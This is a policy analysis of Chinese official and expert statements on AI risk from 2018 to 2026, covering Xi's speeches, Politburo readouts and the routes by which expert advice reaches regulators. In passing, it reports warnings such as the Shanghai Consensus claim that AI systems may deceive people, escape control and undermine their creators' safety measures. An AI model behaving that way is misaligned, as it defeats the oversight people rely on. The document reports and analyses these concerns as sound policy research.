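Zheng's remarks on risk are more general. ChinaTalk's contributor found that he had called AI a double-edged sword, warned that people had used technology to cause disasters, and asked philosophers and lawyers to help with the dangers. The contributor cites no paper by Zheng on the subject. From 2016 to 2021, Zheng listed self-awareness in machines among the great challenges for AI research, so his goal was roughly what Liu, Gao and colleagues feared.

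### What the choice of lecturer can prove

ChinaTalk's contributor thinks we can learn a good deal about Xi from the choice of lecturers. Both had spoken about risk, and the contributor considers Xi's favoured AI experts closer to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the field who warn of catastrophe, than to Yann LeCun, a pioneer who doubts such warnings.

The AGI paper came out in 2021, so it can't be why Gao was picked to lecture in October 2018. He may have held the same views earlier, but the paper doesn't show that. He hasn't made risk his main public theme since then either. In May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) gave staff and students an optional reading list that included an article of his, with a title about seizing AI's "historic opportunity" and understanding Xi's statements on it.

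Zheng made his remarks before his lecture, but they were mild, and many senior Chinese scientists had said as much or more. Logogram's examples are Huang Tiejun, who signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models; Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. If officials had wanted a lecturer famous for worrying about AI, they had better choices than Zheng. And if most candidates of sufficient rank had mentioned risk at some point, the party could have chosen one at random and got a similar result.

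Helen Toner, then at CSET, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Zheng's invitation. She wrote in DigiChina's forum that the choice of an "old-school" computer vision researcher suggested the Politburo had no special interest in recent developments such as language models. This inference is also shaky, because the invitation could be explained by Zheng's seniority, his long service on state research programmes or his experience with robots, which Beijing badly wants for its factories. It shows at most that having called AI dangerous in public did not disqualify him.

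### Four readings of the 2025 text

The specialists in DigiChina's forum wrote within days of the session, and they disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". Compared with 2018, he was right about the wording. Xi had moved from potential risks to unprecedented ones, and from a general wish to prevent them to a system that somebody would have to build. (His July 2026 speech has since gone further.)

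Singer also inferred that the leadership recognised substantial risks from "powerful AI models" and that regulatory action was imminent. The readout offers less support for these inferences. Xi doesn't mention models of any kind, and although he wants faster legislation, he doesn't set a deadline or make a ministry responsible for it.

Toner was struck by how little the message had changed despite the large changes in the technology. She noted that the 2025 readout doesn't mention generative AI, language models, agents or AGI. The 2018 readout strengthens her point, because it did include some technical terms, such as "deep learning" and "autonomous operation". In 2025, with ChatGPT and DeepSeek in the news, Xi spoke only of the "rapid progress" of new-generation AI.

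The silence is hard to interpret. Toner acknowledged that the leaders might be thinking about these issues but not want to put them at the centre of a public message. The editors also had about 500 fewer words to work with, measured in English, and technical detail is easy to cut.

Wagner and Zhou took a middle position, in that they thought Xi had reinforced existing priorities without changing their direction. They doubted that his words would speed up much, since the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. They considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the risks of frontier AI.

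Wagner and Zhou found it unusual for such a document to have a whole paragraph on safety, since a sentence or two is normal. This argument is somewhat overstated, because the 2025 paragraph has only two sentences, and the 2018 readout also had two on safety, of about the same total length. The editors made the subject more prominent without giving it more space. This fits Wagner and Zhou's main claim rather well, and their reading requires the fewest assumptions about the text.

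Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, focused more on economic strategy. She argued that Beijing thinks it can win its contest with the United States by getting AI into use across the economy, and sees no need to race towards AGI. The headline's instruction to officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications" supports her argument. If she is right, the leaders are more likely to be worried about the dangers of widespread use, such as faulty products and leaked data, than about those of a superhuman machine.

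The body of the readout is more evenly divided. In CSET's translation, Xi's paragraph on industry and applications has about 100 words and his paragraph on basic research, chips and software about 90. In the second, he talks of winning "superiority in the field of AI", which Paul Triolo summarized more bluntly as "game on for AI supremacy". ChinaTalk's contributor thought the text was ambiguous about AGI. Xi didn't single it out as a goal, but national planning of computing power would help anyone who wanted to build it.

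Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank, went further and suggested that officials would accept AGI if it were economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Part of her evidence is Xi's phrase "paradigm shift", which Silicon Valley executives also like. But in the readout, Xi uses it to describe what AI can do for scientific research, so it is weak evidence of a view on superhuman machines.

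### The unpublished speech

All these specialists worked from Xinhua's summary, and outsiders still appear to have no fuller text. In July 2026 Dangjian, a website under the party's propaganda department, printed passages from what it called Xi's speech at the 2025 session, but they match the summary word for word. People's Daily was still quoting the same summary in August 2026, sixteen months after the session. Editors at these outlets follow Xi's publications closely and would probably have quoted a fuller text if the party had released one.

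A fuller text of the April 2025 session could change the argument, as one did for the January 2026 session. Xi may have mentioned loss of control in April too. He may also have talked about language models, which would undercut Toner's reading, or spent the extra time on chips.

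## Speeches and party decisions on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Outside the study sessions, Chinese leaders and diplomats have spoken about AI risk at regular party meetings, at the United Nations and Davos, and, in July 2026, at a public event in Shanghai. The table lists the main statements since 2023. "None named" means that the speaker warned of risks or asked for governance without mentioning a particular harm.

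| Date | Speaker or body | Main audience | Language on risk | Family of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Politburo | Officials | Pay attention to "preventing risks" | None named |
| May 2023 | National Security Commission | Security officials | Improve the "security governance" of data and AI | None named |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador | UN Security Council | "Risks beyond human control" | Loss of control |
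| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign governments | AI always under human control; no misuse by terrorists | All four |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum | Party and ministries | An oversight system for AI anquan | None named |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier | Davos | A "gray rhino" | None named |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | World AI Conference | "Risks and challenges" | None named |
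| October 2025 | Fourth Plenum | Party and ministries | Strengthen AI governance | None named |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Scientists | A "double-edged sword" | Mostly ordinary harms |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Foreign leaders and the Chinese public | "Forestall loss of control" | Misuse, loss of control |
| 30 July 2026 | Politburo | Officials | Improve the AI governance system | None named |

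The party's own decisions are the vaguest on AI risk, partly because a decision on the whole economy has room for only a sentence or two on AI. The most specific warnings come from texts for foreign audiences, but this is weak evidence that Beijing talks about runaway AI mainly to impress foreigners. Ding and Li were vague in front of foreigners too, and Xi named technological loss of control in his January 2026 speech to the Politburo.

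### Short orders at home, longer warnings abroad

The Politburo holds regular meetings to make decisions, as well as study sessions. At its meeting on 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, it told officials to take the development of 通用人工智能 seriously, encourage innovation and pay attention to preventing risks. The Chinese term can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. The second meaning is at least as likely here because the meeting was about the economy.

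A month later, the National Security Commission, a party body that Xi chairs, called for better "security governance" of online data and AI. Its summary mentions this right after the need to safeguard political security, so the members may have been thinking more of hostile content and leaked data than of AI escaping human control. At the same meeting, they approved a document on building a monitoring and early-warning system for national security risks in general. Xi used similar words about AI in 2025, so the security bureaucracy is another possible source of his wording, alongside the emergency planners and the AI safety body that analysts have suggested.

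Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, was much blunter in July 2023. He told the Security Council that the world must stop AI from turning into a "runaway wild horse". He also wanted to rule out autonomous killing by machines and to make sure that people could press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes these remarks to show that China is willing to cooperate. It is a memo by MIRI, an American research group that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI. Zhang's own words are clear enough, though, and they show him talking about loss of control three years before Xi did so in Shanghai. An ambassador doesn't set policy, but he presumably had Beijing's approval for a prepared speech to the Security Council.

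Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative that October, at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In the text, published by the foreign ministry, China asks developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that it always remains under human control. China also proposes joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, addresses privacy and discrimination, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. The Initiative therefore touches on all four families of risk, although the passage on public opinion is much more about foreign interference than about what a chatbot may tell Chinese users.

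### Brakes, rhinos and plans

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee on economic and political reform, ordered an oversight system for AI anquan, a term that can mean safety or security. The one-clause order appears in a passage on public safety, next to cybersecurity and close to industrial accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards. The drafters put the management of generative AI in a different passage, on online content and public opinion. They would have had little reason to separate the two if by AI anquan they had mainly meant censorship. This is fairly good evidence of concern beyond social control, though the placement next to cybersecurity suggests that the drafters had hacking in mind at least as much as runaway AI systems.

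Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at Davos in January 2025. He called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a very likely danger that people neglect, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. He promised that China would not compete recklessly. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver must be able to trust before accelerating on a motorway. MIRI quotes him as saying that AI could become an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" or a "Pandora's Box", depending on whether countries agreed on robust rules.

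Ding described a cause of danger but left open what the danger was. Companies racing one another might skip tests for biological weapons knowledge or release a model that leaks its users' data. His comparison with brakes is more revealing, because it presents safety as something that lets China go faster. Three months later, at the study session, Xi wanted "superiority in the field of AI", which is hard to reconcile with a relaxed view of competition but fits the brakes comparison quite well.

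Premier Li Qiang was more cautious at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025. AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, quotes him as saying that the risks of AI had "drawn widespread attention" and that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security. AFP also mentions misinformation, jobs and the "potential loss of technological control", but it is describing the general debate there, not quoting Li. His main proposal was a new organisation for international cooperation on AI, according to the official summary translated by Geopolitechs (2025).

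In October 2025, the Fourth Plenum adopted the party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations call for stronger AI governance through better laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical norms, the same list as in that April's study-session readout. They also name AI, along with fields such as biology, nuclear technology and space, as an area where China should build up its national security capabilities. That could include defence against AI-enabled attacks, but it would also cover much else.

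The government's annual work report of March 2026 also called for better AI governance, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led body that hosts meetings on internet policy. China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026) instead highlighted the report's goal of a "smart economy". The plan's recommendations and these accounts of the work report give ministries very little guidance on which dangers to work on.

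### Scientists first, then the world

Xi said more on 8 July 2026, in a speech to a national gathering of scientists. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated it in *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. Most of the speech is about how China can become a leading science power by 2035, for example by wasting less research money and judging scientists by more than their papers and titles.

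His sixth and last point was about ethics and security. He said frontier technologies such as AI were spreading faster and their "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly clear. He asked for ethical standards for AI and the life sciences, for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for better protection of critical sites and facilities. The last request suggests worries about sabotage, theft or accidents.

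Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The Chinese wording partly supports this, because 日益显现 ("increasingly apparent") describes an effect that people can already see. But "double-edged sword" refers to benefits as well as harms, and it is a cliché that Zheng Nanning, the lecturer at the 2025 study session, had already used. Xi didn't give an example of anything that had gone wrong.

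A week later, in its issue of 15 July, two days before Xi's speech in Shanghai, the party journal Qiushi published an essay on AI titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology always be a tool of humans"). It was signed Wen Ping, a pen name for commentaries. Wen quotes Xi's "double-edged sword" and worries that people will stop judging for themselves and submit to whatever an algorithm recommends. Wen also warns that workers could become mere data labellers, and that an AI system could decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public cannot understand or challenge its decisions.

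Wen borrows Marx's idea that machines extend human powers and should not dominate people. Wen also draws on the Book of Changes and Zhuangzi's story of the cook who carves an ox by instinct. The proposed remedies are more practical and include ethics reviews from research to deployment, legal responsibility for companies, and public education about AI.

The danger in Wen's essay is that people gradually hand over their judgement to AI systems that do what their owners want. This mostly belongs with ordinary harms, but it comes close to loss of control in one respect, because a society that had forgotten how to decide without AI might find mistakes hard to correct. Some Western safety researchers call a similar danger "gradual disempowerment".

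On 17 July, Xi opened the World AI Conference, which he was attending in person for the first time, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). Xinhua reported that his audience included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, the UN secretary-general and delegates from more than 100 countries and international organisations.

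He began with questions for humanity, including how people should live with machines that have begun to think. The second of his four points was about risk. He said that AI should be humanity's "trusted tool" and that countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He called on them to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent abuse, and to ensure that AI is always under human control. Near the end he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control".

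In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi 2026), roughly 160 of about 1,350 words, or 12%, concern risk and regulation, not counting the opening questions. That is only slightly more than the share in the 2025 English readout, about 10%, but Xi was much clearer about what he feared.

### What the translation changes

In the English text, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security", while in Xinhua's Chinese text it gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). Officials use this standard formula to signal that neither should give way to the other. The government therefore appears more preoccupied with safety to foreign readers than to Chinese readers.

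The official English translation also loses part of Xi's sentence on loss of control. In Chinese, he used the pattern 越…越… ("the more … the more") to say that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control, which makes the pace of progress a reason for more precaution. The translators split the sentence in two and wrote of constant refinement instead. MIRI quotes the English with a cut that joins the speed of AI directly to loss of control, which happens to bring it closer to the Chinese.

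"Inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) is harder to interpret. The words literally mean risks that arise inside something and risks that derive from it. If "inherent" refers to the AI model itself, Xi may have been thinking of systems that behave in ways their developers never intended. Two days after the speech, a Xinhua commentary gave technological ethics, data security and regulatory systems as examples of these risks, without sorting them into the two kinds. It also mentioned biased algorithms, invasions of privacy and feeds that show people only what they already like. It warned once that AI could get out of control and turn against human welfare.

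The conference's 15-point chair's statement, published with the speech, is a better clue. One point, on AI agents, calls for stronger "inherent safety capabilities" in the agents themselves and for dealing with the risks that derive from their use. On that reading, an agent that ignores its instructions is an inherent risk, while people losing their jobs to agents that follow instructions is a secondary one. The host government issued the statement, not Xi personally, but his staff and its drafters probably used the terms in the same way.

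It is also more specific than his speech, covering misuse and loss of control in terms that an engineer could start to work with. It calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and a record of what they do. It warns that frontier AI could threaten banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport, and asks the world's leading AI companies, many of which are American, to add guardrails to their models. It also addresses the abuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs.

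Xi encouraged open source in his first point, and the drafters asked for "responsible" open sourcing, but neither explained how to combine it with human control. Once a company has published a model, anyone can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, and no government can recall it.

### What was new

In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati called it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The earlier statements support her claim, at least for the word shikong ("loss of control"), which he had used in January about technology in general.

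The rest of Xi's language is older. The Chinese phrase for keeping AI always under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下) is identical in the 2023 Initiative, and Xi reminded his listeners in Shanghai that he had proposed the Initiative. The wording about monitoring, early warning and emergency response dates from April 2025. In November 2024 he had also agreed with Joe Biden, then the US president, that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI notes. That agreement limits what people may hand over to machines, and someone could support it without considering that a machine might take control by itself.

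A 2025 essay by an official named Chen is weak evidence of earlier concern about loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* finds hints of that concern in the essay because Chen repeated the slogan about "safe, reliable, and controllable" technology. But Xi used that slogan in 2018, and "controllable" can also mean free from dependence on foreign suppliers. If repeating the slogan were enough, almost any Chinese official who has written about technology would count as worried about runaway AI.

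The 2023 Initiative made developers responsible for keeping AI under human control. In his 2026 speech, Xi made it a purpose of laws, monitoring systems and emergency plans, which are the responsibility of governments. He also said this himself, in public, at China's biggest AI event. The speech therefore marks a rise in priority, but its ideas are less new than they would seem to someone who had read only the study-session summaries.

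### Alignment, strategy and regulation

Arcesati doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. She thought the word "inherent" might refer to flaws in model design, and that Xi might be more worried than before about unpredictable AI behaviour. But she took the Qiushi essay as a sign that the party was leaning towards a wider idea of human control, covering human judgement and power as well as machine behaviour.

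The party press mostly followed the essay's line. In an interview about Xi's first question, People's Daily (2026) quoted an academic, Zhu Konglin, who said that AI could now produce outputs that people can't fully predict. He quickly moved on to people's fear of being replaced, and warned that social conflicts would multiply without clear rules for living with AI. His remarks show how the party can turn a worry about machines into one about social stability. Two days later, People's Daily illustrated the question about ethics with pupils who let AI write their homework.

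However, the essay and the newspaper articles can't settle what Xi meant by shikong, since they were written for general readers, who know little about model training. The chair's statement, with its limits on agents and guardrails for frontier models, is closer to the subject of alignment, although it doesn't discuss why a model might pursue the wrong aims. Arcesati's conclusion that the concern is unclear still seems right.

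Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She wrote that leaders used to mention safety last or only briefly, whereas Xi now gave it a prominent place. She attributes the change to Chinese models having nearly caught up. While they lagged, officials saw the dangers of the most advanced models as distant and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now, in her view, China wants to lead internationally, so it has to take up concerns that other countries share.

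Her point about position holds for Shanghai, where risk came second of four, but less well for 8 July, when it came sixth of six, though Xi did give it a point of its own. Her explanation also fits the dates poorly, because Zhang Jun's warning and the Global AI Governance Initiative both date from 2023, well before Chinese models approached the frontier. Diplomatic ambition could still explain those texts, so her argument about international leadership is stronger than her argument about Chinese models catching up.

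Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and the speech doesn't settle the question. Xi may have feared runaway AI, or he may have thought the danger remote but wanted influence in developing countries, to which he also offered 5,000 training places. Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo, on the Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), thought domestic reasons for his appearance mattered as much as geopolitics. The January speech to the Politburo also suggests that domestic reasons mattered, since it was unlikely to be aimed at pleasing foreign governments.

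The most testable prediction came from Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, who expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release, but no early retreat from open source. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) similarly concluded that Beijing would compete hard while putting stability ahead of short-term gains.

Her forecast goes a little further than the text supports. Xi recommended new laws and monitoring systems to all countries, but about China he said only that it was "continuously improving" its rules, and he had used much the same words fifteen months earlier. Events that autumn fit her forecast better. The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) lists a September issue about a Chinese regulator warning of loss of control and biological risks, another on a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework,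 and an October issue on export controls for AI that were "not the end of open weight". Some of this work, however, was surely under way before July.

### How the wording travelled

The Politburo's next economic meeting, on 30 July, told officials to improve the AI governance system, according to Xinhua. In the meeting summary, this comes directly after instructions to push ahead with the AI+ plan and develop new forms of the "smart economy". "Governance" can cover patent rules as well as safety, and the summary doesn't mention risk in connection with AI, although the one from the similar meeting in April 2023 did. If Xi's speech two weeks earlier had made loss of control an urgent matter for the whole leadership, the summary would probably have mentioned risk.

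Other officials quickly passed on Xi's language. On the day of the speech, the state broadcaster released a video clip headlined with the line that AI must always stay under human control, so editors were promoting that line to Chinese viewers as well as foreigners. Three days later, the party committee of Beijing Normal University placed the full speech first in its weekly study digest.

Such channels let lower officials use a leader's phrase. A civil servant who wants money for research on runaway AI, or an agency that wants to make companies test for it, can now quote Xi, and a colleague who thinks the subject far-fetched will find it harder to object in public. But officials could already work on loss of control before he used the term. Sheehan and Singer found it in TC260's framework of September 2025, ten months before the Shanghai speech, so Xi probably strengthened the position of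 people already doing the work.

In November 2026 China hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, said that members were focusing on safe deployment and responsible use of AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). Xi's emphasis was different in two speeches over the next two days. He praised the many large AI models that APEC members had produced when he spoke to business leaders (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi 2026). He told heads of government that the digital economy and AI were "engines of innovation-driven growth" and that he wanted AI to be widely used (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting*, Xi 2026). In the passages on innovation in both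 speeches, he came closest to a warning about technology when he said he wanted "secure" flows of data across borders.

If Xi raised the risk of losing control of AI in July mainly to win over foreign governments, he passed up a good chance to do so again at the trade forum. He may have thought a trade forum was the wrong place to discuss it.

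## How expert advice reaches the leadership

In September 2021, the expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi also called for lasting human control of AI in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and again in July 2026. Sheehan sees the 2021 norms as the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering official policy, and the Initiative as the moment when top leaders endorsed the principle.

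People outside the system don't know who carried the phrase from one text to the other, but they know much more about how experts influence the rules ministries write.

### How experts get into the rules

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers. Something happens in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. Leaders and officials interpret it through Xi's priorities and party ideology. Scholars, companies and journalists then argue about what to do, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into rules. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers.

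Xi sets the direction and can veto what he dislikes, but Sheehan found no sign that he had directed the early AI rules. State media usually credit Xi when he steps in, but they did not do so here, and the rules were less uncompromising than policies he has managed himself. That was the situation in 2023, and Xi has said much more about AI since.

The CAC needs outside help because its expertise is in controlling content. When its officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' staff had to use metaphors to explain. Sheehan (2024) reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that drafters of a single regulation may consult more than a hundred experts. Most of them give general advice, but some write parts of the text, occasionally as members of a formal "expert drafting small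 group" (专家起草小组). Which experts are consulted depends partly on which of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus is in charge, since some bureau heads prefer lawyers and others engineers.

The best-documented case of outside influence concerns food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how delivery apps' algorithms set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights and drove against traffic, and some died. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It caused a public outcry, and the CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article had prompted this requirement.

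This clause has no obvious connection with the CAC's interest in online content, so it's good evidence that outsiders can get a regulator to address ordinary harms. The same episode also shows that there are limits on who may give advice. A sociologist could publish the riders' complaint in a journal, and a magazine under a state-owned publisher could print it, but the riders could not organise around it. Police often detained the leaders of delivery workers' strikes, and after a driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021, the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser.

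Few advisers will argue against party ideology, and officials won't consider proposals that contradict Xi's expressed wishes. Sheehan thinks AI still leaves more room for debate than most subjects, because the problems are new and technical and the ministries haven't spent decades defending their positions. There is presumably less room for debate on subjects where Xi has spoken clearly.

### From the lecture hall to the model law

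A lecture to the Politburo is the most prestigious way for an expert to reach the leaders, and one of the rarest. Xue Lan, a professor of technology policy at Tsinghua University, has given three, according to ChinaTalk's contributor, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. People disagree about whether Xi's 2025 phrase on early warning came from emergency planners or from people worried about AI safety. Xue belongs to both groups and could easily have suggested the phrase, though nothing public shows that he did.

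Standing committees offer more regular access. Xue chaired the one that wrote the 2021 norms. In 2019 it had published eight principles for AI, one of which was that AI should be "secure/safe and controllable". Xi had used almost the same words at the 2018 study session, so the experts took that language from him. In the 2021 norms they added the sentence on human control, and Xi eventually adopted their wording.

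Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering hold the title of academician and often advise the state for decades. Zheng Nanning, an academician who lectured the Politburo in 2025, had been a chief scientist in the state's 863 research programme and had sat on its first expert advisory committee on "informatization". His two hours with the Politburo were therefore a small part of his contact with government, and possibly not the most influential part. The academies also commission work, such as the 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence that Gao Wen co-wrote.

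State think tanks do much of the routine work. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance, which CAICT runs in practice, to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and software for detecting illegal content. Its members held workshops with companies and universities, drafted a voluntary pledge, and wrote technical requirements for news apps that became a certificate by 2020. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms followed in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. Shi Lin, the CAICT official who led that committee, has headed another on AI safety and security since September 2023, and its certifications may help forecast the next rules.

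Internal reports are much harder to study. Chinese think tanks and journalists write "internal reference" papers (内参) that only officials may read, and the CAC commissions reports of its own. Sheehan could reconstruct the first year of the 2019 committee because a slide deck summarising it was on the alliance's website, but such summaries usually aren't published. Anyone who traces influence through published texts may therefore miss the document that persuaded an official.

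Anyone can comment on a draft rule when the CAC publishes it. In April 2023 it proposed requiring the training data and output of generative AI to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model can guarantee. Scholars and companies debated the draft intensely, and the final version that summer was significantly less restrictive. The critics may have changed the regulators' minds. But 17 days after the draft appeared, the Politburo told officials to encourage innovation in AI, which gave the CAC a reason to relax the rules regardless of the comments.

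Companies also have influence, though Sheehan finds that academics carry more weight in Chinese AI policy than in American, where technology executives often dominate the debate. In May 2020, for example, the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, published a report proposing the term "deep synthesis" (深度合成) to replace "deepfake", which the institute considered unscientific and unfair to a promising technology. The new term had not previously appeared in Chinese state media, but in January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of a draft regulation.

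The victory may have hurt Tencent by widening the scope of the regulation. Its researchers had defined deep synthesis broadly to show how useful it could be, and the regulators also adopted a broad definition, which covered AI-written text and image enhancement as well as swapped faces. Sheehan leaves open whether the regulators had planned a broad definition anyway.

The most ambitious attempts to influence policy are drafts of whole laws. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law, and two groups of legal scholars wrote drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one group, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law was the lead author of the other group's draft. Concordia AI reported that in 2025 one of the drafts added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews.

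Zhou went further in a later essay, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. He cites scientists' warnings that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could threaten human survival. He wants the State Council to have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Few Chinese proposals on loss of control are as concrete, and none of the AI rules issued by 2023 includes a similar power.

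So far the scholars have had little success in getting the state to legislate. The national legislature's later plans are vaguer than the 2023 announcement, and Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law. In essays covered by Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang argues that the plans have evolved, not stalled, and that legislators can deal with AI by revising existing laws, such as the one on road traffic. Her argument is reasonable, but the power Zhou proposes to halt a superintelligent system would fit poorly in amendments to laws like that one. Experts were still producing drafts in October 2026, when Concordia AI covered a new batch.

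### The scientists who warn, and those who wait

Andrew Yao is the most eminent Chinese scientist to warn about frontier AI. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004. At Tsinghua he created the "Yao Class", a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. He began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020 and spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023.

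That October, Yao and Xue Lan joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in writing a paper on extreme AI risks. They warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and wanted big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue, a policy scholar, seems to have better access to officials, while Yao has greater scientific authority.

Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of the search company Baidu. He and Yao were senior advisers on the first international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio led for the British government in 2024.

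Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences works more through international bodies. He sat on the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI, and in November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a body with close ties to the CAC. They warned about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and proposed international procedures for stopping dangerous experiments in an emergency. Contributors to the report include people from state telecom companies and the Cyber Security Association of China, though they may not agree with all of it.

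Zeng's report is a useful test of expert influence because the CAC organises the conference and almost certainly knew about the report. Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the CAC had warned of loss of control and biological risks. Zeng and his colleagues may have persuaded it, but Xi's speech in Shanghai came in between, and the CAC could have been repeating his message without any advice from experts.

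Other experts give these dangers less weight. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao Wen described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Gao had co-written a paper on catastrophe from such systems three years earlier. These positions are compatible, since a disaster can be both terrible and remote, but an official who heard both views would have been left with conflicting ideas about what to fund first.

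In November 2025, CAICT researchers ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They gave loss of control over a highly general, self-aware AI a "medium-low" priority because, although it would be very severe, they considered it unlikely soon. Data leaks by chatbots in some industries ranked higher, at medium. The researchers still recommended monitoring and preparing for loss of control.

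The report didn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned publicly that July that advanced AI could help people misuse them. Two months after the report, Yu lectured at the session where Xi, according to the version of his remarks published later, named technological loss of control as a new kind of risk. If that version matches what Xi said, he gave the danger more prominence than Yu's institute had.

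### A letter and four meetings

In 2024 Xi sent Yao a personal letter of high praise. ChinaTalk's contributor treats it as one of several signs that the experts Xi favours take AI risk seriously. The letter is weak evidence of this, because Xi would have had good reason to write it even if Yao had never mentioned AI safety. Yao gave up a career in the United States and has trained a generation of Chinese computer scientists, and Xi wants more people to do both. One can infer only that two years of increasingly blunt warnings hadn't put Yao out of favour.

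Yao's warnings reach foreigners mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West. Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first in October 2023. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines for developers of frontier AI. Its signatories included Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu AI. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the first Chinese firm to sign an international set of safety commitments.

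After a third meeting in Venice, the group met in Shanghai in July 2025. Its "Shanghai Consensus" warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control, and that some existing systems show a tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. Earlier statements had mostly put such risks in the future. The signatories included Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

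Around the same time, Hinton, Yao and two former American technology executives met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference. Hinton was giving speeches about loss of control that week, so he very probably raised it, but the official summary doesn't mention any particular risk. It quotes Chen as wanting AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair" way, a phrase from the April study session. The meeting shows that these scientists can get access to a Politburo member, though Chen's published reply was generic.

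### CnAISDA

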